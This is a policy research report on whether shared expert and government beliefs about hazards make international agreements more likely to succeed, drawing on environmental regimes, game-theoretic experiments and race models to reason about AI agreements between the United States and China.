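# Expert consensus on AI hazards and the success of international AI agreements

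## What does the claim say, and what counts as success?

International agreements are the main way states try to limit hazards, or sources of possible harm, that no country can deal with alone. Some are legally binding, while others are only political commitments. Their record is uneven. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, listed the arrangements for the ozone layer, Antarctica and the Rhine among those that many observers regard as effective, and those for the climate, desertification and some regional fisheries among the relative failures. Political scientists have debated the reasons since the 1970s. One school argues that states act together when they come to understand a danger in the same way. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because governments are discussing hazards such as AI-assisted weapons development and loss of control,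 in which a highly autonomous system acts in ways its operators can neither predict nor correct.

The claim is a prediction that states are more likely to conclude an agreement, join it, obey it and reduce the harm through it if there is greater consensus on a technology's hazards and their mechanisms before they negotiate. Consensus is the degree to which a group of people or governments share a belief, and a mechanism is the chain of causes by which they believe a hazard produces harm. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) contains an early version of the claim for AI: international consensus on risks and opportunities could make effective action easier, while the wide differences among experts, which may grow as AI spreads, could hinder it. Nobody appears to have tested the prediction directly on AI agreements, so the evidence comes from older cases, and any conclusion about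 AI is an inference from them.

A consensus found years after an agreement was signed may be a product of the agreement rather than a cause of it, since, as Young points out, agreements themselves generate knowledge and help their members towards a shared understanding. Consensus on AI may also come too late for some hazards if it forms only after visible harm. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) expects beliefs about AI risk to converge as the risks become more apparent, and expects dialogue between experts to speed this up. But according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, some AI hazards may call for international action before they materialise.

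A loose definition could also make the claim automatically true. Political scientists often study "regimes", meaning agreements together with their rules and institutions. Most start from Stephen Krasner's definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and procedures on which states' expectations converge. Krasner counts beliefs about facts and causes among the principles, so shared beliefs are already part of what they are supposed to explain. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) contrasts this with Robert Keohane's narrower definition, which requires explicit rules that governments have accepted. The narrower definition suits a test better because researchers can first establish what people believed and then check whether a text followed.

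The claim is that P(*A* | high *C*) is greater than P(*A* | low *C*) among cases that are otherwise alike, where *A* is an agreement and *C* is consensus before the talks. One failure despite perfect consensus would not refute it. But a researcher needs to include cases in which states considered or negotiated an agreement and did not conclude one. A study that looks only at existing treaties omits these non-agreements.

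### Three kinds of consensus

Consensus may exist among experts, among governments, or between experts and the governments they advise. For example, biologists and AI researchers in the United States and China might all come to believe that an AI model could help a novice design a pathogen. If the US government accepts their finding but the Chinese government sees it as a pretext to restrict exports, there is consensus among the experts but not between the governments. The reverse could happen if an attempted attack frightened both governments while researchers still disputed whether a model had helped the attacker. Consensus could also exist only between each government and its own experts, if American experts and officials all thought the hazard was grave while Chinese experts and officials all thought it was slight.

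In practice, governments agree more about some AI hazards than others. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an analysis from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that almost no government disputes the concern about biological and chemical weapons, while loss of control is the most debated of the dangers it lists. Governments can also move together for reasons that have little to do with experts. In 2025 the G7 issued a statement on AI and prosperity that dealt almost exclusively with benefits, although its earlier statements had acknowledged risks. Lawfare attributes the change chiefly to the Trump administration's influence, and also to geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success.

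Experts can share a good deal and still fail to persuade governments. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the AI safety movement in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, Kalish found that the movement had many attributes of an epistemic community but gained no lasting influence on policy in either country. The term "epistemic community" comes from Haas's *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and policy, and means a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs, values, tests of validity and a policy aim.

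It matters whether a study measures consensus among governments or among experts. Governments about to sign an agreement have usually settled on some common account of the problem, so a correlation between their consensus and agreements is easy to find but hard to interpret. Expert consensus is a more interesting predictor because observers can often see it years before diplomats meet.

### What the beliefs are about

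"Consensus on AI risk" is too coarse a thing to measure. A causal belief is a belief about what causes a harm and what would reduce it, as distinct from a belief about what is right, and it breaks down into four questions:

1. How large is the problem?
2. What causes it?
3. What harm follows, and for whom?
4. What would reduce it?

In the pathogen case, people may agree that the danger is serious but disagree about whether novices lack knowledge, which a model can supply, or laboratory skill, which it may not. They may also disagree about whether an outbreak would stay in one region. Even if they agreed on all this, they could still prefer different remedies: filters on the model's answers, tighter security around the model, or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

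Some of the best-known evidence on AI experts bears on only part of this list. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The two clusters disagree largely about causes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises points on which AI researchers across the world converge, but those points concern what to study. Researchers who disagree about how likely loss of control is can still agree that better tests for it are needed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a survey that would fit the claim more closely, asking experts in the United States and China what they believe the risks are and which methods are most promising against each.

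The words "for whom" matter because the ease of negotiation depends partly on who is harmed. The review chapter *Intergovernmental institutions* notes that states negotiate more easily when each of them both causes a problem and suffers from it than when one group upstream harms another downstream. If everyone agrees that a factory poisons only the country downstream, that consensus gives the upstream state no reason of its own to pay for a filter. So the content of a consensus matters as well as its existence, and some kinds of consensus could make an international agreement less likely.

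Consensus also differs from certainty. If ten experts each put the chance of some AI catastrophe at "anywhere between 1 and 30 per cent", they have full consensus but are very uncertain, because they all know little about the problem. If five are instead sure that the chance is nil and five are sure that it is high, everyone is certain but there is no consensus. Governments sometimes act despite uncertainty. GCSP observes, for example, that loss of control appears in national threat assessments although the science remains unsettled.

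Whether a consensus is true is a separate question. Haas warned that shared understandings can have serious unintended consequences even when those who hold them mean to serve the common good. He pointed to Stephen Van Evera's work on the "cult of the offensive", the faith in attack that European military planners held before 1914. Under Haas's definition, members of an epistemic community must apply common internal tests of validity, but their beliefs need not be true. Anyone testing the claim therefore has to assess what people believed at the time, without favouring beliefs that later proved right. A false consensus could lead states to sign, join and obey an agreement, at considerable sacrifice, without reducing the harm.

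### Five levels of success

"Success" needs the same unpacking, because an agreement can do well by one standard and badly by another.

| Level | Question | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Did the negotiating states adopt a text? | Non-agreements |
| Participation | Which states joined? | All the states whose conduct affects the hazard |
| Depth of obligations | How much change do the rules require? | What states would have done anyway |
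| Compliance | Does conduct match the rules? | The text |
| Effect on the problem | Did conduct improve or the harm shrink? | What would have happened without the agreement |

Agreements that more states join tend to require less of them. Because joining is voluntary, negotiators have a reason to weaken a text until every relevant state will accept it. Young discusses this tendency using Arild Underdal's term, the "law of the least ambitious programme". Defenders of starting with weak obligations reply that obligations deepen over time. Young says this happened with the ozone layer, but he sees no reason to expect it everywhere. Attendance at a forum is even weaker evidence of success, because it doesn't oblige a state to do anything. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, as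 the first international AI forum to give all 193 member states a seat.

Compliance is the most misleading of the five. In the 1990s a group of scholars reported that states mostly comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds few despite a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the likelihood that the orchestras switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, so high compliance may only show that the treaties require little. It is therefore necessary to measure a treaty's depth, by which Downs and colleagues mean, for practical purposes, how much change the treaty demands compared with how states would have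 behaved if it did not exist.

They added a small model in which two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can cut them together. Each gains in the short run by cheating, and the only deterrent is retaliation, in which both tariffs go back up for a time. A 5 per cent cut holds if the threatened retaliation lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the warning against judging a treaty by compliance without considering its depth does not. Putnam, in *Resurrecting Compliance*, recounts how compliance fell out of favour with empirical researchers because of this and similar work.

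The whaling treaties show that states can comply with an agreement that barely changes what they do. For most of their history, these treaties set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, concluded that compliance was nearly perfect and the effect on behaviour almost nil. Later evidence suggested that some of this compliance was false because the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. States can also comply by accident. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, pollution fell with output, which put those states in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties that had not changed their behaviour.

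A rule can also have an effect even when people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, but they probably drive more slowly than they would without one. Los Angeles has violated American air quality standards for decades, but Raustiala reports that the number of days a year when its smog exceeded the limit fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999, by an official estimate. He acknowledges that other factors may have contributed.

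For effect on the problem, Young gives a formula from the research literature:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

AP is actual performance, NR is what would have happened with no regime, and CO is the collective optimum, the best result the states could have reached together. Suppose emissions of a pollutant would have been 100 units without an agreement, are now 60, and could at best have been 20. Then E = (60 − 100) / (20 − 100) = 0.5, so the agreement has delivered half of what was possible. The measure's weakness is that nobody observes NR or CO. Young calls it attractive in concept but hard to put into practice, and many scholars, including Raustiala, ask only whether an agreement produced the desired changes in behaviour. Others use "effectiveness" even more loosely. Hasenclever and colleagues note that the word covers both members' obedience to the rules and the achievement of the regime's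 purposes, so a finding that consensus makes regimes "more effective" may refer to either.

### Rival explanations

At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace of AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* records that both also doubted whether an international agreement was feasible. They therefore saw obstacles other than disagreement about the remedy, and any evidence for the claim has to account for at least five of these.

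Most of the literature treats states' interests as the most important influence on whether agreements succeed. On a malign problem, states' interests conflict, and each state gains by leaving the effort to others. If interests decide the outcome, agreements will fail on malign problems even when everyone understands the problem well, and will come easily on benign ones even when the science is limited. Young doubts that the type of problem matters this much and often finds the design of the rules more important. Friendly states have managed Atlantic tuna badly, while the Cold War rivals built a successful regime for Antarctica.

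Realists argue that agreements follow the wishes of the strongest states and change when the balance of power between them shifts. Young's review rejects the strict version of this view, in which a single dominant state must take part, but finds that a coalition of influential states willing to lead seems important. Kalish attributes the AI safety movement's limited influence to competition between the great powers.

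When a dangerous product has a cheap substitute, governments lose little by accepting the science and signing an agreement. An observer who records only the scientific consensus and the signing will credit the agreement to the consensus, when the cause was the cheap substitute.

An agreement that every party wants may still be blocked if the parties can't verify each other's compliance. Chatham House cites both a lack of incentive and a verification problem to explain why the United States and China have no enforceable agreement on AI. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to training processes and confidential model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. Both obstacles would remain even if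 the two governments held identical beliefs about the hazards.

A shock, such as an accident or a sudden discovery, can also push governments into talks, whatever the experts thought beforehand. The effects of shocks are hard to separate from those of consensus because, as Haas observed, officials often seek expert advice only after a crisis, and sometimes the experts' own findings are the shock. When an alarming result, a new consensus and a treaty all arrive within a few years, the order of events alone cannot show whether the result or the consensus produced the treaty.

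## How could shared causal beliefs change what states agree to?

Hasenclever and colleagues sort explanations of regimes into three schools, which stress states' interests, power or knowledge. Theories based on interests or power mostly assume that governments already know what they want, whereas those based on knowledge begin with a government that faces an unfamiliar technical problem and has not worked out what it could lose. On this view, shared causal beliefs lead to agreements by changing what governments take their interests to be.

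### From uncertainty to a common policy

The best-known theory of this kind is Peter Haas's account of epistemic communities. Its causal logic has three stages: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

He takes his definition of uncertainty from the political scientist Alexander George. Officials are uncertain when they must choose without adequate information about the situation or without the general knowledge needed to predict the outcome of each option. To fill this gap, they need an account of how some physical or social process works and what would happen if they intervened. Usually only specialists can supply one, and neither raw data nor better intelligence about other governments' intentions can replace it.

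Haas's journal issue contains two explanations of why officials listen to experts. One, based on organisation theory, is that officials defer to anyone who can offer credible technical advice. The other, based on political theories, is that leaders defer only when the advice serves aims they already have or wins them allies. Haas allows for both. Even a cynical leader may not know what is in his interest, especially after a shock, when it is hard to tell who his allies are or what will keep him in power. And once he has delegated a question to experts, they may keep control of it after the crisis has passed.

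Experts then interpret the problem. They can explain what causes it and who would win or lose from each response, trace its links to other problems, help a government identify its interests, and draft the policy. Much of their influence comes from narrowing the list of options. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Suppose a government asks how to stop novices from using AI to make pathogens. If its advisers believe the main obstacle for a novice is laboratory skill, they may never suggest filters on AI models to the minister. The minister still chooses, but from a list that reflects the advisers' causal beliefs.

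Officials can also use expert advice in ways the experts did not intend. Haas mentions that some leaders seek advice to legitimise a policy they have already chosen, and can then blame the experts if it fails. Others cite statistics about a danger to justify delaying action until someone else is in office.

The third stage begins when members of the community gain posts in regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats. Their beliefs then shape routine work, such as background reports and briefings for diplomats. If the community spans several countries, its members can give each government the same account of the problem. A government they have persuaded can also press that account on other governments. Policies converge, and Haas argues that the resulting cooperation may last even after the strongest states lose the power to compel it. He applied the theory to the ozone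 layer and to pollution in the Mediterranean, and Emanuel Adler applied it to nuclear arms control.

Haas distinguishes an epistemic community from an interest group by what its members would do if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. They would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the whaling case, for instance, M. J. Peterson distinguishes the scientists who studied whales from both the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners. Haas's test is clear in principle but hard to apply to a community whose beliefs no one has yet seriously challenged.

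Haas argues that researchers who want to show that a community had influence should identify its members, establish what they believed, trace what they did, and work out which plausible outcomes their influence ruled out. They should also compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and look at policy before, during and after its activity. Few studies go that far. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research had focused on groups of scientists and on single cases. A single case can show how a community changed a policy, but not how often communities with as much consensus fail to change one.

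Haas acknowledged limits to the theory, concluding that experts' influence on what states do depends heavily on the international distribution of power. He drew on John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped plan the postwar settlement between Britain and the United States. Earlier research on science policy had found that scientists had only slight and temporary effects. But it also found that officials tended to settle issues on political grounds when the evidence was ambiguous and experts split into factions, which is one reason to expect consensus to matter.

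### Consensual knowledge

Peter Haas's father, Ernst, had developed a related theory that emphasized what people know more than who tells them. He used the term "consensual knowledge" for beliefs about cause and effect that the relevant people generally accept but continue to test. In *When Knowledge Is Power* (1991), he bases his approach on what he calls a bet that decision makers form their idea of their own interests by combining political objectives with technical knowledge. They need both. For example, a government that wants to protect its coast but does not know what is killing the fish does not yet have an interest in any particular treaty.

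Haas distinguishes two ways in which international organisations change. In "adaptation", they add or drop activities without questioning the theory behind them. In "learning", they question that theory and redefine their purpose, using consensual knowledge supplied by an epistemic community. His example is the World Bank. In 1945 its task was to rebuild Europe, by 1955 it was to spur industrial growth in developing countries, and by 1975 it was to eliminate poverty. This would count as adaptation if the Bank had merely added new tasks to old ones, and as learning if it had changed its purpose because a new theory of development showed how the successive purposes fitted together. The two can look the same from outside, since both can produce a longer list of activities. Haas called this a typology, not a theory, and did not test it against rival explanations.

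In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), Ernst Haas argued that experts can reach consensus, but only temporarily. Answering the complaint that experts always disagree, he wrote that they do so in the early stages of a new theory or technology, when they also tailor the facts to their favoured goals, but that periods of consensus come later. He thought permanent consensus would be incompatible with scientific inquiry. His example of a temporary consensus was nuclear energy in the 1950s and 1960s, when the dissidents were few and outside the policy-making process. But if dissidents had no access to officials, the consensus that officials saw was partly a result of whom they consulted.

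The commodity negotiations of the 1970s show that shared causal beliefs may not produce the cooperation its supporters want. Developing countries wanted a Common Fund, designed by the UN's trade and development body, to stabilise the prices of raw materials. Drawing on research by Robert Rothstein, Ernst Haas reports that developing and industrialised countries agreed on many of the specific economic arguments but still disagreed about whether to act on them, because the former wanted price stabilisation to serve equity and the latter wanted efficiency. They eventually settled on a fund that differed from the original proposal. Peter Haas, citing later work by Rothstein, says instead that the new consensus was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, so the attempt at coordination collapsed. He concluded that experts' influence leads to coordination only if their causal beliefs show a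 need for it.

### Is it the knowledge or the scientists?

Critics object that the epistemic community theory explains outcomes by the influence of scientists and not by what is known. Peter Haas himself writes that his approach is mainly concerned with a community's political influence, not the correctness of its advice. In Haas (2001), how far experts' principles take hold internationally depends on their political influence, which he describes as the ability to persuade others, gain a hold on important institutions and keep that influence over time. Such a theory could be right even if the state of knowledge made no difference. In that case, a well-connected group with weak evidence would succeed where a well-informed group without connections would fail.

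Haas cites studies of pesticide regulation in which states reacted differently to the same expert evidence. Britain and the United States did so over aldrin and dieldrin, and Canada and the United States over alachlor. If the evidence was the same, it cannot explain why the policies differed. The experts' position inside each government might explain it, as might the farm lobby or the legal system. Haas concedes that such cases make it unclear how well consensual knowledge predicts what states do.

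His defence is that ideas need people, whom he calls "cognitive baggage handlers", to carry them into institutions. This is a reasonable description of how governments work, but it adds a second variable, access to officials, to the claim about consensus. A fair test would measure both how far experts share a belief and how much access they have. Otherwise a study might attribute the effects of access to consensus. The distinction between the two could also explain why the AI safety movement in Kalish's study failed to gain lasting influence.

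### A simple decision rule

A stylised rule helps to show where beliefs enter a government's choice. It is only an illustration, and no real government decides this way. Suppose a state signs an agreement if

p × m × L > c

Here *p* is the chance of harm that the government believes it faces, *m* is the share of that harm it believes the measure would remove, *L* is the loss if the harm occurs, and *c* is the cost of signing. The left-hand side is the loss the government expects to avoid. Suppose every state puts *L* at 100 and *p* at 0.2, so they agree on how large and how likely the harm is.

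| State's belief about the measure | Expected loss avoided | Cost of signing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It removes half the harm (*m* = 0.5) | 10 | 4 | Signs |
| It removes a tenth of the harm (*m* = 0.1) | 2 | 4 | Refuses |
| It removes half the harm (*m* = 0.5) | 10 | 12 | Refuses |

Two states with identical views of the hazard can therefore make opposite choices at a cost of 4 because they disagree about the remedy. If an expert panel persuaded the sceptical government to raise its estimate of *m* from 0.1 to 0.5, that government would sign. Peter Haas's theory predicts this effect. But if the cost rises to 12, both states refuse even if they fully agree on the hazard and the remedy. Experts could then change the outcome by finding a cheaper or more effective measure, or by showing that the danger was greater than anyone had thought.

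Convergence alone may not help, because the rule depends on which beliefs governments converge on. If the panel had persuaded the more hopeful government that the measure removed only a tenth of the harm, both governments would have refused at a cost of 4. Something like this happened in the commodity talks, in Peter Haas's account. Consensus is also not strictly necessary. A government that puts the danger at 10 per cent and thinks the measure removes all of it expects to avoid a loss of 10, as does a government that puts the danger at 50 per cent and thinks the measure removes a fifth of it. They could sign the same text while disagreeing about both numbers, although they might later argue over how to amend it.

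### Why consensus does not stop free riding

The rule also leaves out the main difficulty of collective action, which is that a state can benefit from what other states do even if it refuses to sign. Under the rule, a state gets the measure only if it signs.

If ten identical states hold the beliefs in the table's first row and all of them sign, the measure removes half the harm. Each state avoids an expected loss of 10 at a cost of 4, so it ends up 6 better off. But if each state's participation contributes a tenth of the effect, a state that stays out while the other nine sign avoids a loss of 9 at no cost, which is better than it would do by signing. However many others sign, a state's own signature costs it 4 and brings it a benefit of only 1, although the benefit to all ten states together is 10. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the effort to the rest, even if they all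 understand this and hold identical beliefs about the hazard. Better science can raise the benefit that states expect from the measure, but the problem would remain until each state expected a benefit of more than 4 from its own participation.

A catastrophe threshold can change these incentives. Suppose the measure removes half the harm if all ten states take part and does nothing if even one stays out. When the other nine have signed, signing is worth 10 to the tenth state and costs it 4, so it wants to sign. If it expects another state to refuse, signing is worth nothing, so it wants to refuse too. The states no longer gain by cheating on a successful agreement, but they face a coordination problem because each needs enough confidence that the others will take part. An agreement can supply that confidence without threatening anyone if the states know where the threshold is.

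In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this reasoning with groups of ten players. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, but lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

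The payoffs show why a known threshold helps. If everyone gives 15 chips, the group reaches exactly 150. A player who then holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost €0.05 return, but triggers a loss of €15, so no one has a reason to cheat. Other versions of the game changed what the players knew. In one, the threshold stayed at 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In another, the loss stayed at €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. With the threshold uncertain, each chip after the first 100 reduces the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. That is worth roughly €0.15 to the contributor, or €0.20 with the direct return. Since an expensive chip costs €1, players again gain by holding it back, even though contributing it is worth €2 to the group.

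The players' behavior roughly matched this arithmetic. Groups that knew the threshold generally avoided the catastrophe, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold was.

In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied how wide the range of possible thresholds was. They found a sharp dividing line between narrow ranges, where cooperation often succeeded, and wide ranges, where it almost always failed. The payoffs of the first experiment imply a similar line, because an expensive chip is worth its price to the contributor only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Research that cut the range from 100 chips to 50 would be a large scientific advance, but it would not remove the incentive to free ride.

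These experiments separate consensus from certainty more cleanly than historical cases can. In every version, all the players received the same information about the danger, so consensus was always high, but the versions differed in how precise that information was. A group can fail even when its members all believe that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200. For AI, this implies that a consensus that some level of capability would be catastrophic might achieve little unless experts could also identify that level within fairly narrow limits. The inference is loose because the players were individuals with a few euros at stake and identical wealth and exposure, while states differ in both, negotiate repeatedly and can punish each other.

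### When ignorance makes bargaining easier

Some theorists hold that a clearer shared understanding of a problem can make states less willing to sign an agreement. Young's *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) argues that negotiators find it easier to settle on rules when they cannot foresee how those rules will affect them. Young took the phrase for this condition, "veil of uncertainty", from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. A state that might turn out to be either a polluter or a victim of pollution has some reason to accept rules that treat both fairly, but once it knows which it is, it bargains for its own side.

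Suppose a measure works only if two states both adopt it, at a cost of 4 each. It will spare one of them a loss of 10 and do nothing for the other, but no one knows which. Each state expects to avoid a loss of 5 on average, so both are willing to sign. If scientists discover before the signing that only the northern state is at risk, the southern state withdraws and the measure fails. The two states now agree about who is in danger, but the discovery has prevented an agreement that would have saved 10 at a total cost of 8.

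The northern state could still rescue the deal by paying the southern state 5 to take part, which would leave each with a net gain of 1. Na and Shin had already shown that states may form more successful agreements before they learn how the benefits will be distributed than afterwards. *International environmental agreements under uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2012) examines whether that result holds with any number of states and with partial learning. It also proposes a scheme of such transfers that can offset the harm from learning or even make learning beneficial. So the veil of uncertainty matters most where states can't or won't pay each other.

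The veil argument concerns uncertainty about who will gain, but states may also be uncertain about the overall size of the problem. Kolstad (2007), in *Systematic uncertainty in self-enforcing international environmental agreements*, modelled states that share the same uncertainty about costs and benefits and stay in an agreement only while it is in their interest. He found that this uncertainty by itself reduces the number of states that join, and that learning could raise or lower membership, depending on the details. His result contradicts the idea that ignorance is generally useful, but it doesn't support the expectation that more science always helps.

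These models give a theoretical reason why a consensus that a danger threatens only some states may weaken the case for an agreement. They also suggest that an early consensus that a hazard is real, reached before anyone can say who will suffer most, might be easier to act on than a later, more detailed one. This is a prediction from theory, and the models behind it leave out most of what diplomats do.

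### Races and beliefs about AI

In a technology race, signing may mean giving up a lead, so the cost *c* includes the prize that a state might have won. Shared knowledge of a hazard can fail to stop such a race, as a small example shows. Two states compete for a prize worth 40. If both are careful, or if both rush, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins. Each state that rushes adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100.

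If both states are careful, each can expect 20. A state that rushes alone expects 40 minus 10, or 30, so it is tempted to rush. If both rush, each expects nothing, because an expected loss of 20 cancels an expected prize of 20. But a state that stayed careful while its rival rushed would expect to lose 10. Both therefore rush, although they hold the same correct beliefs about the danger and would prefer that both were careful. On these numbers, the temptation disappears only if each state believes that rushing adds more than 20 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A consensus at 30 points would therefore end the race without an agreement, while a consensus at 10 points would leave it unchanged. An agreement would be valuable but hard to keep if states believed the added risk was above zero but below 20 points.

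Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a fuller model in which development teams can take fewer safety precautions to go faster. They found that danger rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about each other's capabilities and their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also study the role of information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where rivals weigh safety against performance and may or may not know how capable the other side is. In a model of this kind, the effect of information depends on what a state learns. A state that discovers it is far ahead can slow down and take precautions, while two states that discover they are level have more reason to neglect safety.

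Knowledge about hazards and knowledge about rivals may have opposite effects on states' willingness to restrain AI development. If American and Chinese scientists met to compare evidence on loss of control, they might converge on a higher estimate of the danger, which would favour restraint. But they might also intensify the race if they revealed how close their laboratories were in capability. Studies that use meetings between experts as a sign of growing consensus would not distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge.

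*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines how beliefs would affect the terms of an AI agreement. It describes a scenario in which the NATO states and China have capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and examines what would have to happen before they raised the cap. The conditions for raising it can be judged by how accurately they track whether the risk has fallen, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to each state, and whether they have a precedent in earlier treaties.

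The paper assumes that states with a stronger belief in large-scale AI risk would care less about sovereignty, precedent and ease of verification. This assumption is modeled on nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and the paper attributes states' later willingness to accept international nuclear inspections to beliefs of this strength. A stronger belief in the benefits of AI would make accuracy more important, because states would lose more if a cap stayed in place after the danger had passed. Under the decision rule, beliefs about risk raise the value of signing, while beliefs about benefits raise what a state gives up by signing. Evidence that AI is becoming powerful could raise both at once.

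Under the proposal, the parties could also make expert consensus a condition for relaxing the cap, by appointing a council of AI safety experts and raising the cap only with its approval. But governments might weigh the hazards differently from the council, for instance by caring more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI systems, or they might be more or less cautious than the experts. According to the paper, governments would probably see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join the agreement. The parties could instead ask the council to judge narrower technical questions, such as whether researchers had solved a listed set of safety problems, but expert consensus would then help only if governments had already agreed on which questions the experts should answer.

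The paper states these assumptions but doesn't formally model or test them. It also assumes much of what the claim about consensus needs to explain, by supposing that the parties regard AI as comparable in danger to nuclear war in the 1960s. One reason it gives is that leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement to that effect. The other is that states willing to negotiate such a cap would probably share that conviction. The second reason may well be true of the states that negotiate, but it cannot show whether the conviction would lead them to negotiate.

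## How can consensus on hazards and mechanisms be measured?

To test these theories, researchers need to know what experts and governments believed before negotiations began, and how widely they shared those beliefs. Most established methods measure beliefs about hazards, such as whether a danger is real or how severe it is. Fewer methods compare beliefs about mechanisms.

### Counting published papers

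One way to estimate consensus in a field is to count how many of its papers accept a given proposition. The best-known counts concern the proposition that humans are causing global warming. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes classified the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003. None rejected the proposition, and she counted 75 per cent as accepting it. That figure includes papers on the impacts of climate change and on ways to limit it, whose authors she took to accept the proposition implicitly.

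The search phrase affects which papers a literature count includes. Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) records that Oreskes had searched for "global climate change", not "climate change" as her essay first stated. The shorter phrase returns many more papers.

Cook and colleagues carried out a larger count in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 on a scale from explicit endorsement to explicit rejection. Two people rated each abstract without seeing its authors or journal. The two raters initially disagreed on 33 per cent of the endorsement ratings. They still disagreed on 16 per cent after comparing their reasons, and a third person settled those.

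In the final ratings, 3,896 abstracts endorsed the proposition, 78 rejected it, 40 called the cause uncertain and 7,930 took no position. The size of the consensus depends on the denominator. Endorsements made up 33 per cent of all abstracts but 97 per cent of those that took a position, and more than 99 per cent of all abstracts did not reject the proposition. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021) found four sceptical papers in a sample of 3,000 and expressed the consensus as a share of all publications. The apparent rise from 97 to over 99 per cent is therefore not evidence that climate scientists changed their minds.

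How a researcher classifies abstracts that state no position matters even more. For the period and search phrase that Oreskes had used, Cook and colleagues counted only 28 per cent of abstracts as endorsements, because they did not assume that papers on impacts or remedies accepted the human cause of global warming. Yet the lack of a stated position can be a sign of consensus, since scientists seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts. When Cook and colleagues asked scientists to rate their own papers, they classed more than half of those with neutral abstracts as endorsements, though only 14 per cent of the scientists contacted replied.

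A paper's silence about a hazard would be harder to interpret in AI research than in climate research. A researcher who writes about faster chips may take the danger of losing control of AI systems for granted, reject it, or never have thought about it. Paper counts also tend to cover one proposition at a time. The climate counts measured agreement about what causes warming, but not about who would suffer or which policies would help.

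The main advantage of papers for testing the claim about agreements is that they have publication dates. A researcher can look up what scientists published in the years before a negotiation, but cannot go back and survey the experts of 1980.

### Surveys and the Delphi method

Researchers can use a survey to ask the same people separate questions about severity, causes, victims and remedies, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had a response rate of 10 per cent, so its results could be skewed if experts with strong views were more willing to reply. Respondents to a single survey also have no chance to discover that they have misread a question or overlooked an argument.

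The Delphi method, in use since the 1960s, tries to fix this second problem by putting the same questions to a panel several times. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used it to collect the views of 272 experts on 24 AI risks:

1. In September 2025 the experts answered individually. For severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible those groups were for addressing it. They could add written reasons.
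2. In October they saw charts of the panel's answers and the reasons other experts had given, without names, and could revise their own ratings.
3. In November they repeated the exercise with the results of the previous round. By the end, 214 of the 272 had completed all three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues set a strict rule for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90 per cent of ratings had to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60 per cent had to be exactly on it. They set no such rule for severity because each expert gave a spread of probabilities instead of a single rating. Their severity figures average the experts' beliefs, so a reader can't infer from them alone that the experts agreed.

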